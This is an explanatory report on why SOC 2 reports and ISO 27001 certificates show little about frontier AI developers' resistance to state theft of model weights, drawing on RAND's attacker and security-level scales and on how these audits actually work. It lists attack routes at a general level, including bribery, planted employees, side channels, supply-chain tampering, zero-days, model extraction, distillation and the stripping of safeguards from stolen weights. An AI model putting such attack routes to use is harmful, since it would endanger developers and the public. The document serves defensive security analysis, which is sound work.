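# Why commercial security certifications say little about resistance to state attackers

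## Certifications, state attackers and model weights

Companies that hold other people's data often pay a private auditor to examine their information security, then show the result to customers. The best-known results are the SOC 2 report, which is most common in the United States, and the ISO 27001 certificate, which is used worldwide. Here, "commercial certification" refers to both of these and to similar documents.

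A customer who receives a company's clean audit report or security certificate learns that an outside firm examined the company's security arrangements and found them in order. The customer probably learns very little about whether the company could resist a foreign intelligence service, because neither document specifies an attacker that the company must be able to keep out. This gap matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They hold files that a government might spend a great deal to steal, and outsiders may take their certificates as evidence that the files are safe.

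### The two documents and their buyers

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a report that an independent accounting firm issues under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report is technically an attestation, not a certificate, because the accountant signs an opinion on a claim made by the company's own management. Management claims that the company's controls meet a set of criteria for security and, if it chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A control is a measure for reducing a risk, such as removing a departing employee's account within a day. Management also describes the system that the claim covers, and the auditor examines nothing outside this scope. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so the public tends to see only a badge on a website.

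ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it, but private certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies oversee many of these certifiers. The certifier judges a management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation decides which controls it needs and keeps them working. The certificate is a short document with the organisation's name and a statement of scope. Two companies with identical-looking certificates may run quite different controls, since each chooses its own based on its view of the risks.

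Most of the demand for security certifications comes from other businesses. Underhill (2026) reported in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* that enterprise buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits to judge suppliers during procurement. A large company may depend on hundreds of software suppliers and cannot inspect them all, and a supplier cannot open its systems to every customer who asks. Both can instead rely on one audit, whose result the supplier can send to every customer. The audit also gives the buyer's staff a record that they checked the supplier, which is useful if the supplier later loses the buyer's data. An audit can serve these purposes without considering attacks by a hostile government.

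Organisers of voluntary schemes also have a reason to set requirements that many companies can meet. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares several possible regimes for AI developers. It rates a hypothetical industry-run certification "medium-low" for the security it would achieve, partly because the organisers might weaken the standards to encourage firms to join. Only government-enforced standards with independent government penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) are rated "high". These ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes, not measurements of SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but commercial certifications probably face some of the same pressure to weaken their standards.

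### What a state would gain from model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. Someone who copies them can avoid the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the American research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief would also need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

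A state could therefore avoid much of the expense and delay of catching up. It could also use the model without the developer's restrictions. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards are in the weights, and an adversary who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model. The Cipher Brief, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, says China could use such a model for military applications, to find unknown software flaws for operations against American infrastructure, and to speed up AI research. The second use has become more pressing. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses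 was months away.

There is good evidence of a motive to steal model weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the distillation of American models, which means training other models on their outputs. It named six Chinese firms that had drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weight files, so the advisory is not evidence that weights have been stolen.

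According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of its time, citing examples from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

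### Five grades of attacker and five of defence

RAND's work is valuable largely because it makes the vague term "state attacker" more precise. RAND (2024) sorts attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system would need to withstand it.

| Operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
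|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
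| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

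Resources define each category, and the titles are only illustrations. A government can mount a cheap OC2 operation if the target doesn't justify spending more. The two categories that RAND associates with state institutions, OC4 and OC5, differ tenfold in people and a hundredfold in money. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that a leading state cares about most.

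The definitions of the security levels use less confident wording at higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system can. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, and thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Others have since begun to draft an SL5 standard. The levels are cumulative, and the benchmark for each lists concrete measures. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL5 also requires all weights except those in production use to be kept on a network with no outside connection.

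The overview tables for RAND's benchmarks refer to some outside standards, although RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a compliance regime. SL3 includes US government requirements for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems. SL4 includes the strictest tier of the federal programme for authorising cloud services, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 do not appear in the tables.

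The leading developers' positions on this scale are not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. This account is second-hand, and the sources are unnamed. If the sources are right, both companies could keep out most criminals but could not count on keeping out a government.

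### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND also listed 38 methods that an attacker might use, which it calls attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. Corporate security teams deal with four of these categories every day: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, difficult forms of access to data or networks, physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

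Ordinary office security rarely addresses some of the methods available to state attackers. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. It can enter a building or plant a device in one. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. An intelligence service can also tamper with equipment, services or code before the target receives them, which is why the SL3 benchmark covers the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. It can keep a stock of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the vendor and the security community, so a company that installs every update on the day of release is still exposed.

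RAND judges that most of the attack vectors are enough to compromise an organisation on their own, and spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. Strict password controls do little to stop a bribed engineer who is authorised to log in. Good marks on the controls a certificate covers therefore do not show that an organisation is protected against routes the auditor never considered.

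### How RAND scored the attacks

For each attack vector, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation in each category would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND asked experts to imagine an average technology company at about SL1, plus any specific defence the attack has to overcome. An operation counted as a success if it contributed directly to stealing the weights, even if it did not complete the theft. The scores are therefore not the odds that a particular developer will lose its model, and they should be lower for a developer with better defences.

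RAND reports that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, with a score of 1, but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. They are:

- hidden backdoors in access control products
- extraction of a model
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as stray electromagnetic emissions
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of hardware security
- armed break-in
- placement of a candidate in a job
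- attacks through leverage over the organisation

The count is rough, because the table of scores has a ninth row that fits the description, military takeover, and RAND says "about a dozen" elsewhere. "Feasible" is a low bar, since any score above 1 qualifies. Backdoors score only 2 even for OC5, while candidate placement scores 1 for a crime syndicate, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

Bribery, tampered suppliers and stockpiled zero-days are not among the eight vectors, because criminals can use them to some degree. RAND already gives bribery a 4 for OC3, while access to zero-days at scale rises from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4. A state's advantage therefore lies less in a few secret techniques than in being good at nearly everything. In the full table, two vectors get the top score for OC3, nine for OC4 and twenty for OC5.

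These numbers are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people: six government national security staff, six security industry experts, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They gave estimates, commented on the tentative results, and in some cases debated them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. RAND then used a rounded "center of mass" of their views, excluding any claim that documented attacks contradicted.

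The experts agreed much more closely on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5, which unfortunately are the categories that matter for judging resistance to states. They disagreed most about zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks. Their views on defence varied even more. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspected that its scores were too low because many state attacks stay secret and states can cheaply reuse tools they have already built.

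The study dates from 2024, and a revision that June made only minor changes: acknowledgments, formatting and an addition to an appendix. The main sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applied the same method to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It reprinted the definitions of the five operational capacities and security levels unchanged, renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, and listed 44 vectors for its own subject. Its new feasibility ratings concern know-how, so the scores for weights are still those from 2024.

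Some of those scores are probably out of date. RAND marked the AI-specific attacks as liable to change very rapidly. It gave an OC4 operation at most a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at distillation, but the American agencies say commercial firms were soon doing it on an industrial scale. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the low scores for OC1 and OC2 may be the first to go out of date.

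## What a SOC 2 examination checks

A SOC 2 examination starts from a company's promises to its customers, whereas RAND's security levels start from an attacker and work back to the defences needed to stop it. The rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) give the company a great deal of choice over what the accountant examines.

### What management decides

Before the accountant tests anything, management chooses the service that the report will cover, the categories of criteria, the type of report and the period. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (*Journal of Accountancy*, 2011), by the chairman of an AICPA task force on the criteria, describes these choices. The "system" under examination includes people, procedures and data as well as machines, but only those behind the chosen service. A company can therefore have a clean report on its payroll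 product even if the accountant never looked at its research network.

Management then writes a description of the system. This description must meet nine criteria, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). Two were new at the time, and they require management to state its principal commitments to customers and to disclose system incidents.

Management also makes a written assertion that the description is fair, that the controls are suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, that they worked throughout the period. Signing the assertion used to be optional, but it has been required for all reports dated from May 2017, according to Moss Adams' *AICPA updates SOC engagements with SSAE No. 18*. Even a new report describes the past. ANS (2025), a British provider of managed IT services, dated its assertion 13 October 2025 for a period that ended on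 31 July.

### The Trust Services Criteria

The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 but did not change the criteria, as EY noted in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022).

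*SOC 2 Reports and Penetration Tests* (DeKock, 2024) describes security as generally the only category that a report must cover. The AICPA's text is slightly looser, since it lets an accountant report on any of the five categories alone. In practice, though, even a report on availability alone would use the security criteria, because the security category consists entirely of "common criteria" that apply to all five. These criteria fall into nine groups.

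| Group | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| CC1, control environment | 5 | Ethics, board oversight, reporting lines, competent staff |
| CC2, communication and information | 3 | Getting relevant information to staff, directors and outsiders |
| CC3, risk assessment | 4 | Setting objectives and identifying risks, including fraud |
| CC4, monitoring | 2 | Checking that controls work and reporting those that don't |
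| CC5, control activities | 3 | Choosing controls and putting them into policies |
| CC6, logical and physical access | 8 | Logins, permissions, buildings, old equipment, malicious software |
| CC7, system operations | 5 | Finding weaknesses, handling incidents, recovering from them |
| CC8, change management | 1 | Authorising and testing changes to systems |
| CC9, risk mitigation | 2 | Business disruption and suppliers |

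The 17 criteria in groups CC1 to CC5, out of 33 in total, reproduce the principles of a general framework for internal control by COSO, a joint committee of accounting and finance associations. CC1.1, for example, requires that a company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". The other 16 criteria have more to do with computers but are almost as general. CC6.6, the closest to the subject of outside attack, requires access measures "to protect against threats from sources outside its system boundaries" but does not specify how strong those threats might be.

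The AICPA lists more specific "points of focus" under each criterion. Those for CC6.6 include firewalls and extra authentication for people who log in from outside. Under the AICPA's text, management may adapt a point or consider something else instead, and the accountant need not assess whether the company has addressed each one. DeKock, an accountant who specialises in these reports, says SOC 2 has no explicit requirement for any particular control. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* contradicts the AICPA's text by saying that the 2022 points "introduce new control requirements".

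Many SOC 2 criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, the AICPA interprets these objectives as the company's commitments to its customers and what the system must do to fulfil them. The commitments are usually in contracts, service agreements or public statements. Two companies that promised different things could therefore meet the same criterion with quite different defences. If a company never promised to withstand a foreign intelligence service, it will not fail the examination because it is unable to do so.

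A company can consider state attackers in its own risk assessment. The points of focus for CC3.2 suggest that it identify threats from malicious acts and estimate how likely they are. But the accountant has no fixed strength of attack to judge the controls against.

### Two types of report and four kinds of test

A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of one date. Controls are suitably designed if they would meet the criteria when people operate them properly. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes each test and its result.

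The period a report covers can be short. The *Journal of Accountancy* article said in 2011 that there was no generally accepted minimum. The ANS report covers twelve months. The report for QuesTek Innovations (2025), an American materials-design company, covers the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024, and only the security category. Both are Type 2 reports, and a customer who saw only a badge could not tell them apart.

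Accountants can test a control by asking the staff responsible for it, watching someone carry it out, inspecting the records it leaves, or repeating it themselves and comparing the results. An answer from staff is weak evidence on its own, so accountants usually combine it with another method. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022) tells companies that they need a reliable system for recording how their controls operate, so that they can prove it to the auditor.

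The auditor rarely looks at every record. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* describes one accounting firm's approach. For a Type 1 report, the auditor looks at a single example of each control, such as one completed background check. For a Type 2 report, the auditor picks a random sample without the company's input. If managers are supposed to review user accounts every month, the auditor generally checks two to four months out of twelve.

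Auditors take larger samples for controls that operate more often. The AICPA's guide for auditors, *SOC 2 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization* (2018), leaves sample size to their professional judgment. A small sample can easily miss an occasional failure.

### How an auditor tests the removal of leavers' accounts

The removal of leavers' accounts illustrates what this testing involves. Criterion CC6.2 requires that "user system credentials are removed when user access is no longer authorized". It gives no deadline, so the company sets its own. Suppose its control requires the IT department to disable a departing employee's accounts within one business day.

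The auditor reads the policy and asks the personnel and IT departments how they carry it out. The auditor then gets a list of everyone who left during the period. The company produced this list, so the auditor has to consider whether it is reliable. It might be missing a contractor who never appeared in the personnel system. If 200 people left, the auditor might select 25 at random and compare each person's last day with when their account was closed, according to the system log.

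The result takes up one row in a long table, which lists the control in the company's words, the test ("inspected termination records and system logs for a sample of leavers"), and the outcome. If the company closed all 25 accounts on time, the outcome is usually "no exceptions noted". If one stayed open for four days, the auditor reports an exception, and management can add a response explaining what happened.

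An auditor can find exceptions and still issue a clean opinion. The auditor weighs each exception's nature, cause, frequency, severity and effect on the criterion, according to Open Exam Prep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants. One account closed late may not matter much if managers also review all accounts every quarter and would have caught it. Customers will find the exceptions only in the full report.

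Worse failures lead to a modified opinion. A qualified opinion means the controls met the criteria except in some stated respect. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread. The auditor can also decline to give an opinion, for instance because the company withheld evidence.

The leavers test shows a customer whether a company promptly closes former employees' accounts, which resentful leavers or criminals who buy stolen passwords could otherwise use to get in. It shows almost nothing about the company's resistance to an intelligence service that recruits a current employee or steals that employee's password, because the account is supposed to be open. The Cloud Security Alliance article distinguishes controls that operate effectively, meaning people apply them consistently, from controls that are adequate, meaning they address all the relevant risks.

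### Parts left to suppliers and customers

Most software companies rent computers from a cloud provider and use other suppliers. Management chooses how the report treats these suppliers, as Blanco and Best (2022) explain in *Cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans*. With the "inclusive" method, the description and the tests cover the supplier's relevant controls, while with the "carve-out" method, the report describes what the supplier does but leaves out its controls. Moss Adams' *SOC Reporting* says most reports use the carve-out method.

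Carve-outs make sense because a large cloud provider has its own SOC 2 report and could hardly admit a separate auditor for every customer. But the reader of a carved-out report also has to get the supplier's report, and perhaps those of the supplier's own suppliers, to find out whether anyone examined the building where the data sits. The company is still responsible for managing its suppliers under CC9.2, and the auditor can check, for example, that it reviewed them once a year. That review may consist of reading another SOC 2 report, so it is a modest safeguard against a state that tampers with a supplier's product.

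The report also lists "complementary user entity controls", which the audit firm Linford & Co describes as controls that remain the customer's responsibility. A provider might offer two-step login but leave the customer to turn it on. The auditor tests only the provider's controls. Fieldguide's *Complementary user entity controls* says access tasks are missed most often, including the removal of terminated employees. So a provider can pass the test of whether it removes its own former employees' access while a customer's former employees still have working accounts on the same service.

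### Whether SOC 2 requires a penetration test

SOC 2 does not require penetration tests or vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known weaknesses. Both appear in the AICPA's criteria under points of focus, which are optional. The point of focus under CC4.1 lists penetration tests, ISO certifications and internal audits among the evaluations that management might use. CC4.1 itself requires only that a company evaluate whether its controls are present and functioning. Vulnerability scans appear in a point of focus under CC7.1.

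The compliance firm risk3sixty says in *Are pen test and vulnerability scans required for a SOC 2 report* that a company can meet CC4.1 with other regular assessments, such as ISO 27001 certification. An ISO 27001 certificate can therefore serve as evidence in a SOC 2 examination without anyone having attacked the system.

Even sources with a commercial interest in penetration testing say that SOC 2 doesn't explicitly require a penetration test. DeKock wrote his article in partnership with a penetration testing company, and the security consultancy Kroll sells such tests. Both recommend a test.

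Auditors can be somewhat stricter than the written criteria. According to Moss Adams' *Do I Need a Penetration Test for SOC Compliance?* (2026), if there has been no penetration test, they may record a gap or ask for other evidence that the company finds and fixes its weaknesses. The auditor can still issue a report without a test. A company's own commitments can also make a test compulsory. DeKock says a company must have one if a customer's contract demands it, and Kroll says an auditor will report a finding if the company's policy promises a yearly test and it cannot show that one took place.

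When a company has had a penetration test, the auditor treats the tester's report as evidence and does not repeat the attack. Moss Adams' account suggests that auditors check whether the test fell within the audit period, whether it covered the systems in scope, and whether the company fixed the serious flaws or at least had a plan to. Some auditors do this critically. Moss Adams lists tests too narrow to meaningfully evaluate external attacks among the common causes of delay.

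The AICPA sets no minimum length, required method or pass mark for a penetration test. Even a good test has limits that the tester and the client agree on in advance. A tester with two weeks and permission to probe a web application cannot closely reproduce a state operation at the level RAND calls OC4.

### What nobody had to try

An auditor can complete every step of a SOC 2 examination, and give a clean opinion, without anyone having tried to:

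- trick an employee into giving up a password
- exploit a flaw in the company's software, whether or not the vendor knew of it
- get from an ordinary laptop to the most sensitive servers
- copy valuable data out of the network to see if anyone noticed
- bribe or blackmail an engineer, or get an agent hired
- enter the office under a pretext and plant a device
- tamper with equipment or code before it reached the company
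- find out whether an intruder was already inside

A thorough penetration test would cover some of this list, mostly the items near the top, but few companies would hire testers to try to bribe their staff.

Some of the controls an auditor examines do relate to these attacks. The points of focus mention background checks, restrictions on physical access and the detection of unusual activity. For background checks, the auditor samples new employees and confirms that the company ran a check on each. This test does not show whether the check would have exposed a candidate whom an intelligence service had spent a year preparing.

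### The case for SOC 2

Defenders of SOC 2 can fairly say that it was never meant to simulate an attack and that it replaced something much worse. Before 2011, companies that wanted to reassure customers about security often used a SAS 70 report, which the AICPA had designed in 1992 for controls that could affect customers' financial statements. According to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, SAS 70 had no set criteria for controls, so each provider chose which ones to include and the auditor looked only at those. Companies nevertheless advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified". Gartner, a research firm, called the widespread misuse "deceptive and harmful".

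SOC 2 corrected much of this. Every company must now address the same criteria for the categories it chooses, and its managers must put their claims in writing. Customers who would once have received a list of frequently asked questions, based on no agreed standard, can now read an independent accountant's findings.

Routines are also worth checking because most companies face criminals far more often than spies, and many intrusions begin with an old account or a missing update. A company that can't reliably close the accounts of people who have left probably can't do the much harder work required at RAND's higher levels. A bad SOC 2 report is therefore a useful warning even to someone worried about state attackers, although a good one is little evidence that the company could resist them.

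The full Type 2 report is far more informative than the badge. It describes the boundary of the system, the commitments behind the word "objectives", the suppliers left out, the customer's own duties and every exception the auditor reported. A public version, called SOC 3, gives the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results. The article in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy* told auditors to consider, before accepting the work, the risk that people might misread the full report, and to agree with management on restricting it to readers who understand internal control.

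Zeltser, a security executive, says the SOC 2 report has become a checkbox in supplier questionnaires, helped by software from companies such as Vanta and Drata that made SOC 2 affordable for start-ups. For many companies, the aim shifted from demonstrating a strong security programme to passing a yes-or-no check. The company chooses the auditor and what the examination covers, and it has reason to leave out its weakest processes and avoid periods when it knows that controls failed. Auditors win repeat business by working quickly and keeping clients happy.

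Zeltser bases this on experience and conversations with other security chiefs, and does not measure how often it happens. But the incentives follow directly from the AICPA's rules on who makes which choices. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which systems the company left out. If the boundary excludes systems a buyer depends on, even a rigorous audit gives the buyer no assurance about them.

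## What an ISO 27001 audit checks

An ISO 27001 auditor starts with how an organisation decides which controls it needs, whereas an accountant doing a SOC 2 examination compares a company's controls with a fixed set of criteria. The ISO 27001 certificate covers the management system, which is the organisation's routine for finding, treating and reviewing risks, and is not a rating of the resulting defences.

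The introduction to the current edition of the standard, ISO (2022), says outsiders can use the standard to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements". Certificates for the previous edition expired on 31 October 2025, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult, so a valid certificate should now refer to the 2022 text.

### The required clauses

The requirements of ISO 27001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that claims to conform must meet all of them. They are meant to suit organisations of every size and type, so a dental practice and a frontier developer follow the same requirements.

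| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4, context | Work out which issues and outside parties matter to its security, and set the scope |
| 5, leadership | Have top management set a policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities |
| 6, planning | Assess risks, decide how to treat them and set security objectives |
| 7, support | Provide competent staff, make them aware of the policy and control its documents |
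| 8, operation | Carry out the risk assessments and the treatment plan |
| 9, performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have top management review the system |
| 10, improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and keep improving |

Clause 4 of ISO 27001 lets the organisation decide what its management system covers. According to ISO/IEC 27006-1, the companion standard for certifiers, the system can cover the whole organisation or only certain sections of it (ISO, 2024). An AI developer could therefore certify the service its customers use and leave out the computers it trains models on. It would still have to consider how the two depend on each other, and an auditor should ask about that.

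Clause 4 also requires the organisation to consider external issues that affect its security, but it does not list hostile governments as one. ISO has since added only one external issue by name, climate change, in a February 2024 amendment.

### How an organisation sets its own threshold

Clause 6.1.2 sets out the risk assessment. The organisation first writes its risk criteria, which must include criteria for accepting a risk. It then identifies what could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates each risk's consequences and "realistic likelihood", uses the two to determine a risk level, and compares that level with its own criteria.

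Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation then chooses how to treat each risk and determines which controls the treatment needs. It can reduce a risk, share it through a contract or insurance, or stop the activity that causes it. According to the definitions in ISO/IEC 27006-1, it can also keep the risk "by informed choice". The risk owners must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is what remains after treatment.

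The organisation uses Annex A of the standard only at this point, to check that it has not overlooked anything. The annex has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to soc2auditors' *ISO 27001*. Of these, 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. They include background checks, supplier agreements, malware protection and collecting information about threats. A company that collects this information may well learn that foreign states are interested in firms like it, but the control does not require it to be able to stop them.

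ISO's notes describe the controls in Annex A as "possible" controls and allow an organisation to design others or take them from any source, though many people think the Annex A controls are compulsory. The organisation records its choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, and the reasons for excluding any control in Annex A. The statement must also record whether each necessary control is implemented, so it can include controls that are only planned.

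### Accepting the risk of theft by a foreign state

Suppose a firm of 3,000 people trains AI models and includes the weights in the scope of its certification. It scores the likelihood and the consequences of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Its criteria allow a risk owner to accept any risk that scores 10 or less. ISO 27001 doesn't prescribe the scale or the threshold.

The firm's risk register includes theft of the weights by a foreign intelligence service. The firm rates the consequences 5 and the likelihood 3, for a score of 15, which is too high for it to accept. It introduces two-step login and cuts the number of people who can reach the weights. It then lowers the likelihood to 2, which its scale calls "unlikely", and the score falls to 10. The head of research, who owns the risk, signs off on what remains.

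This firm can conform to ISO 27001. It has set criteria for accepting risk, identified the risk and its owner, estimated consequences and likelihood, compared the result with its criteria, treated the risk and obtained the owner's acceptance. Clause 6 requires each of these steps, but no clause limits how much risk an organisation may accept. If the firm had set its threshold at 8, it would normally have had to do more about the same risk, but it would have received the same certificate.

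An auditor could still object to several things:

- **The likelihood.** It has to be realistic. If the firm had already caught state hackers in its network, or had ignored a government warning, "unlikely" would need a good explanation.
- **The comparison with other risks.** Assessments must give "consistent, valid and comparable results". A firm that rates theft by a criminal gang as likely should be able to say why a better-resourced state is less of a worry.
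- **The criteria.** The firm can change its threshold, but an auditor may reasonably doubt a threshold that rose from 8 to 10 the week before the audit.
- **Promises to others.** A government customer's contract might require protection against foreign intelligence services. If the firm has decided to meet that requirement through its management system, it cannot simply sign the risk away.
- **The controls.** If the firm lowered the likelihood because of two-step login, and half the engineers do not use it, the new score has no basis.

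The first objection is the strongest, but it is hard for a commercial auditor to sustain without access to secret intelligence about who is targeting the firm. The firm could answer several of the others by improving its written justification. An auditor whose only objection was that the defences would fail against an intelligence service would struggle to find a clause that the firm had broken.

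The risk owner who signs off works for the firm, but much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people outside it, for example if a state used the model to attack power grids. Clause 4.2 requires the firm to identify interested parties and their relevant requirements, but lets the firm decide which of those requirements its management system will address.

A developer could instead use the same clauses to decide that theft by a state is unacceptable, choose controls to match and give its auditor much more demanding promises to check. This is a strength of the standard, because the audit can become stricter as the organisation does. But a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether this has happened, and would need the risk criteria and the treatment plan as well as the Statement of Applicability to find out.

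### From the first audit to renewal

The first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, to see whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and checks records and systems to see whether the organisation does what its documents say. The auditor records a nonconformity for any requirement the organisation fails to meet. The organisation must correct major nonconformities before it can get the certificate, but the certifier can accept a plan to fix minor ones.

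The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit, which Elevate Consult compares to a snapshot, and does a renewal audit before the certificate expires.

Guidance in ISO/IEC 27006-1 suggests how auditors might review each control in Annex A. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024), an article by Britain's Chartered Quality Institute, says the guidance marks some controls for "system testing" and others for visual inspection. System testing here usually means looking at a system's settings or the output of testing tools, and the auditor does not try to break in.

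Some accreditation bodies, which supervise the certifiers, expect more evidence of resistance to attacks. In Italy, Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 22/2026* (2026) requires certifiers to establish whether a client regularly undergoes vulnerability assessments, penetration tests or both, in keeping with its level of risk. Certifiers must also check for records of the testers' qualifications and of how the client responded to the results. This is stricter than the SOC 2 criteria, which make such tests optional. But a vulnerability assessment alone may be enough, and Accredia sets no pass mark.

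The same circular lets the certifier presume that a client's cloud service meets the requirements if the provider has an accredited certificate that covers it. Otherwise the certifier has to audit the site. As with SOC 2, a company's clean result may therefore depend partly on another company's.

### Who supervises the certifiers

*Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, published by IT Governance, a company that helps businesses get certified, warns that certificates from outside the recognised accreditation system have no official standing. Within the system, a national body such as Accredia or Britain's UKAS checks that each certifier is competent and impartial. It examines files and procedures at the certifier's offices and sends assessors to watch some audits at clients' premises.

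Under its 2026 rules, Accredia makes four office visits to a certifier to review paperwork in each accreditation cycle, which lasts several years. It also watches one audit if the certifier has issued up to 50 certificates, two if it has issued 51 to 150, and four if it has issued more. A certifier with 150 clients carries out at least 150 audits a year, since every client needs one, and Accredia may watch only two in the whole cycle. Nearly all audits therefore take place without an outside observer.

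The 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 dropped minimum periods of work experience and training for auditors, such as four years of full-time practical work, according to Accredia's *Technical circular DC N° 39/2024* (2024). Certifiers must still show that their auditors have the necessary knowledge and skills. That may be a better test than years of experience, but it leaves more to the certifier's judgement.

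Steve Watkins, who co-edited the 2024 edition and assesses certifiers for UKAS, argues in the CQI article that the rules give users "a consistent level of confidence" in accredited certificates. This is a fair claim about the audit process, since accreditation makes it more likely that two certifiers would apply the same clauses in the same way. But accreditation cannot make their clients set the same risk threshold.

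### Auditor days by headcount

Certifiers base the length of an audit mainly on the number of people whose work falls within the scope. An early edition of the rules, ISO (2007), has a chart of average auditor days for a first certification. An auditor day is one auditor's normal working day, and the totals cover both stages of the audit, including planning and report writing.

| People in scope | Auditor days for first certification |
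|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 |
| 86–125 | 12 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 |
| 2,676–3,450 | 23 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 |

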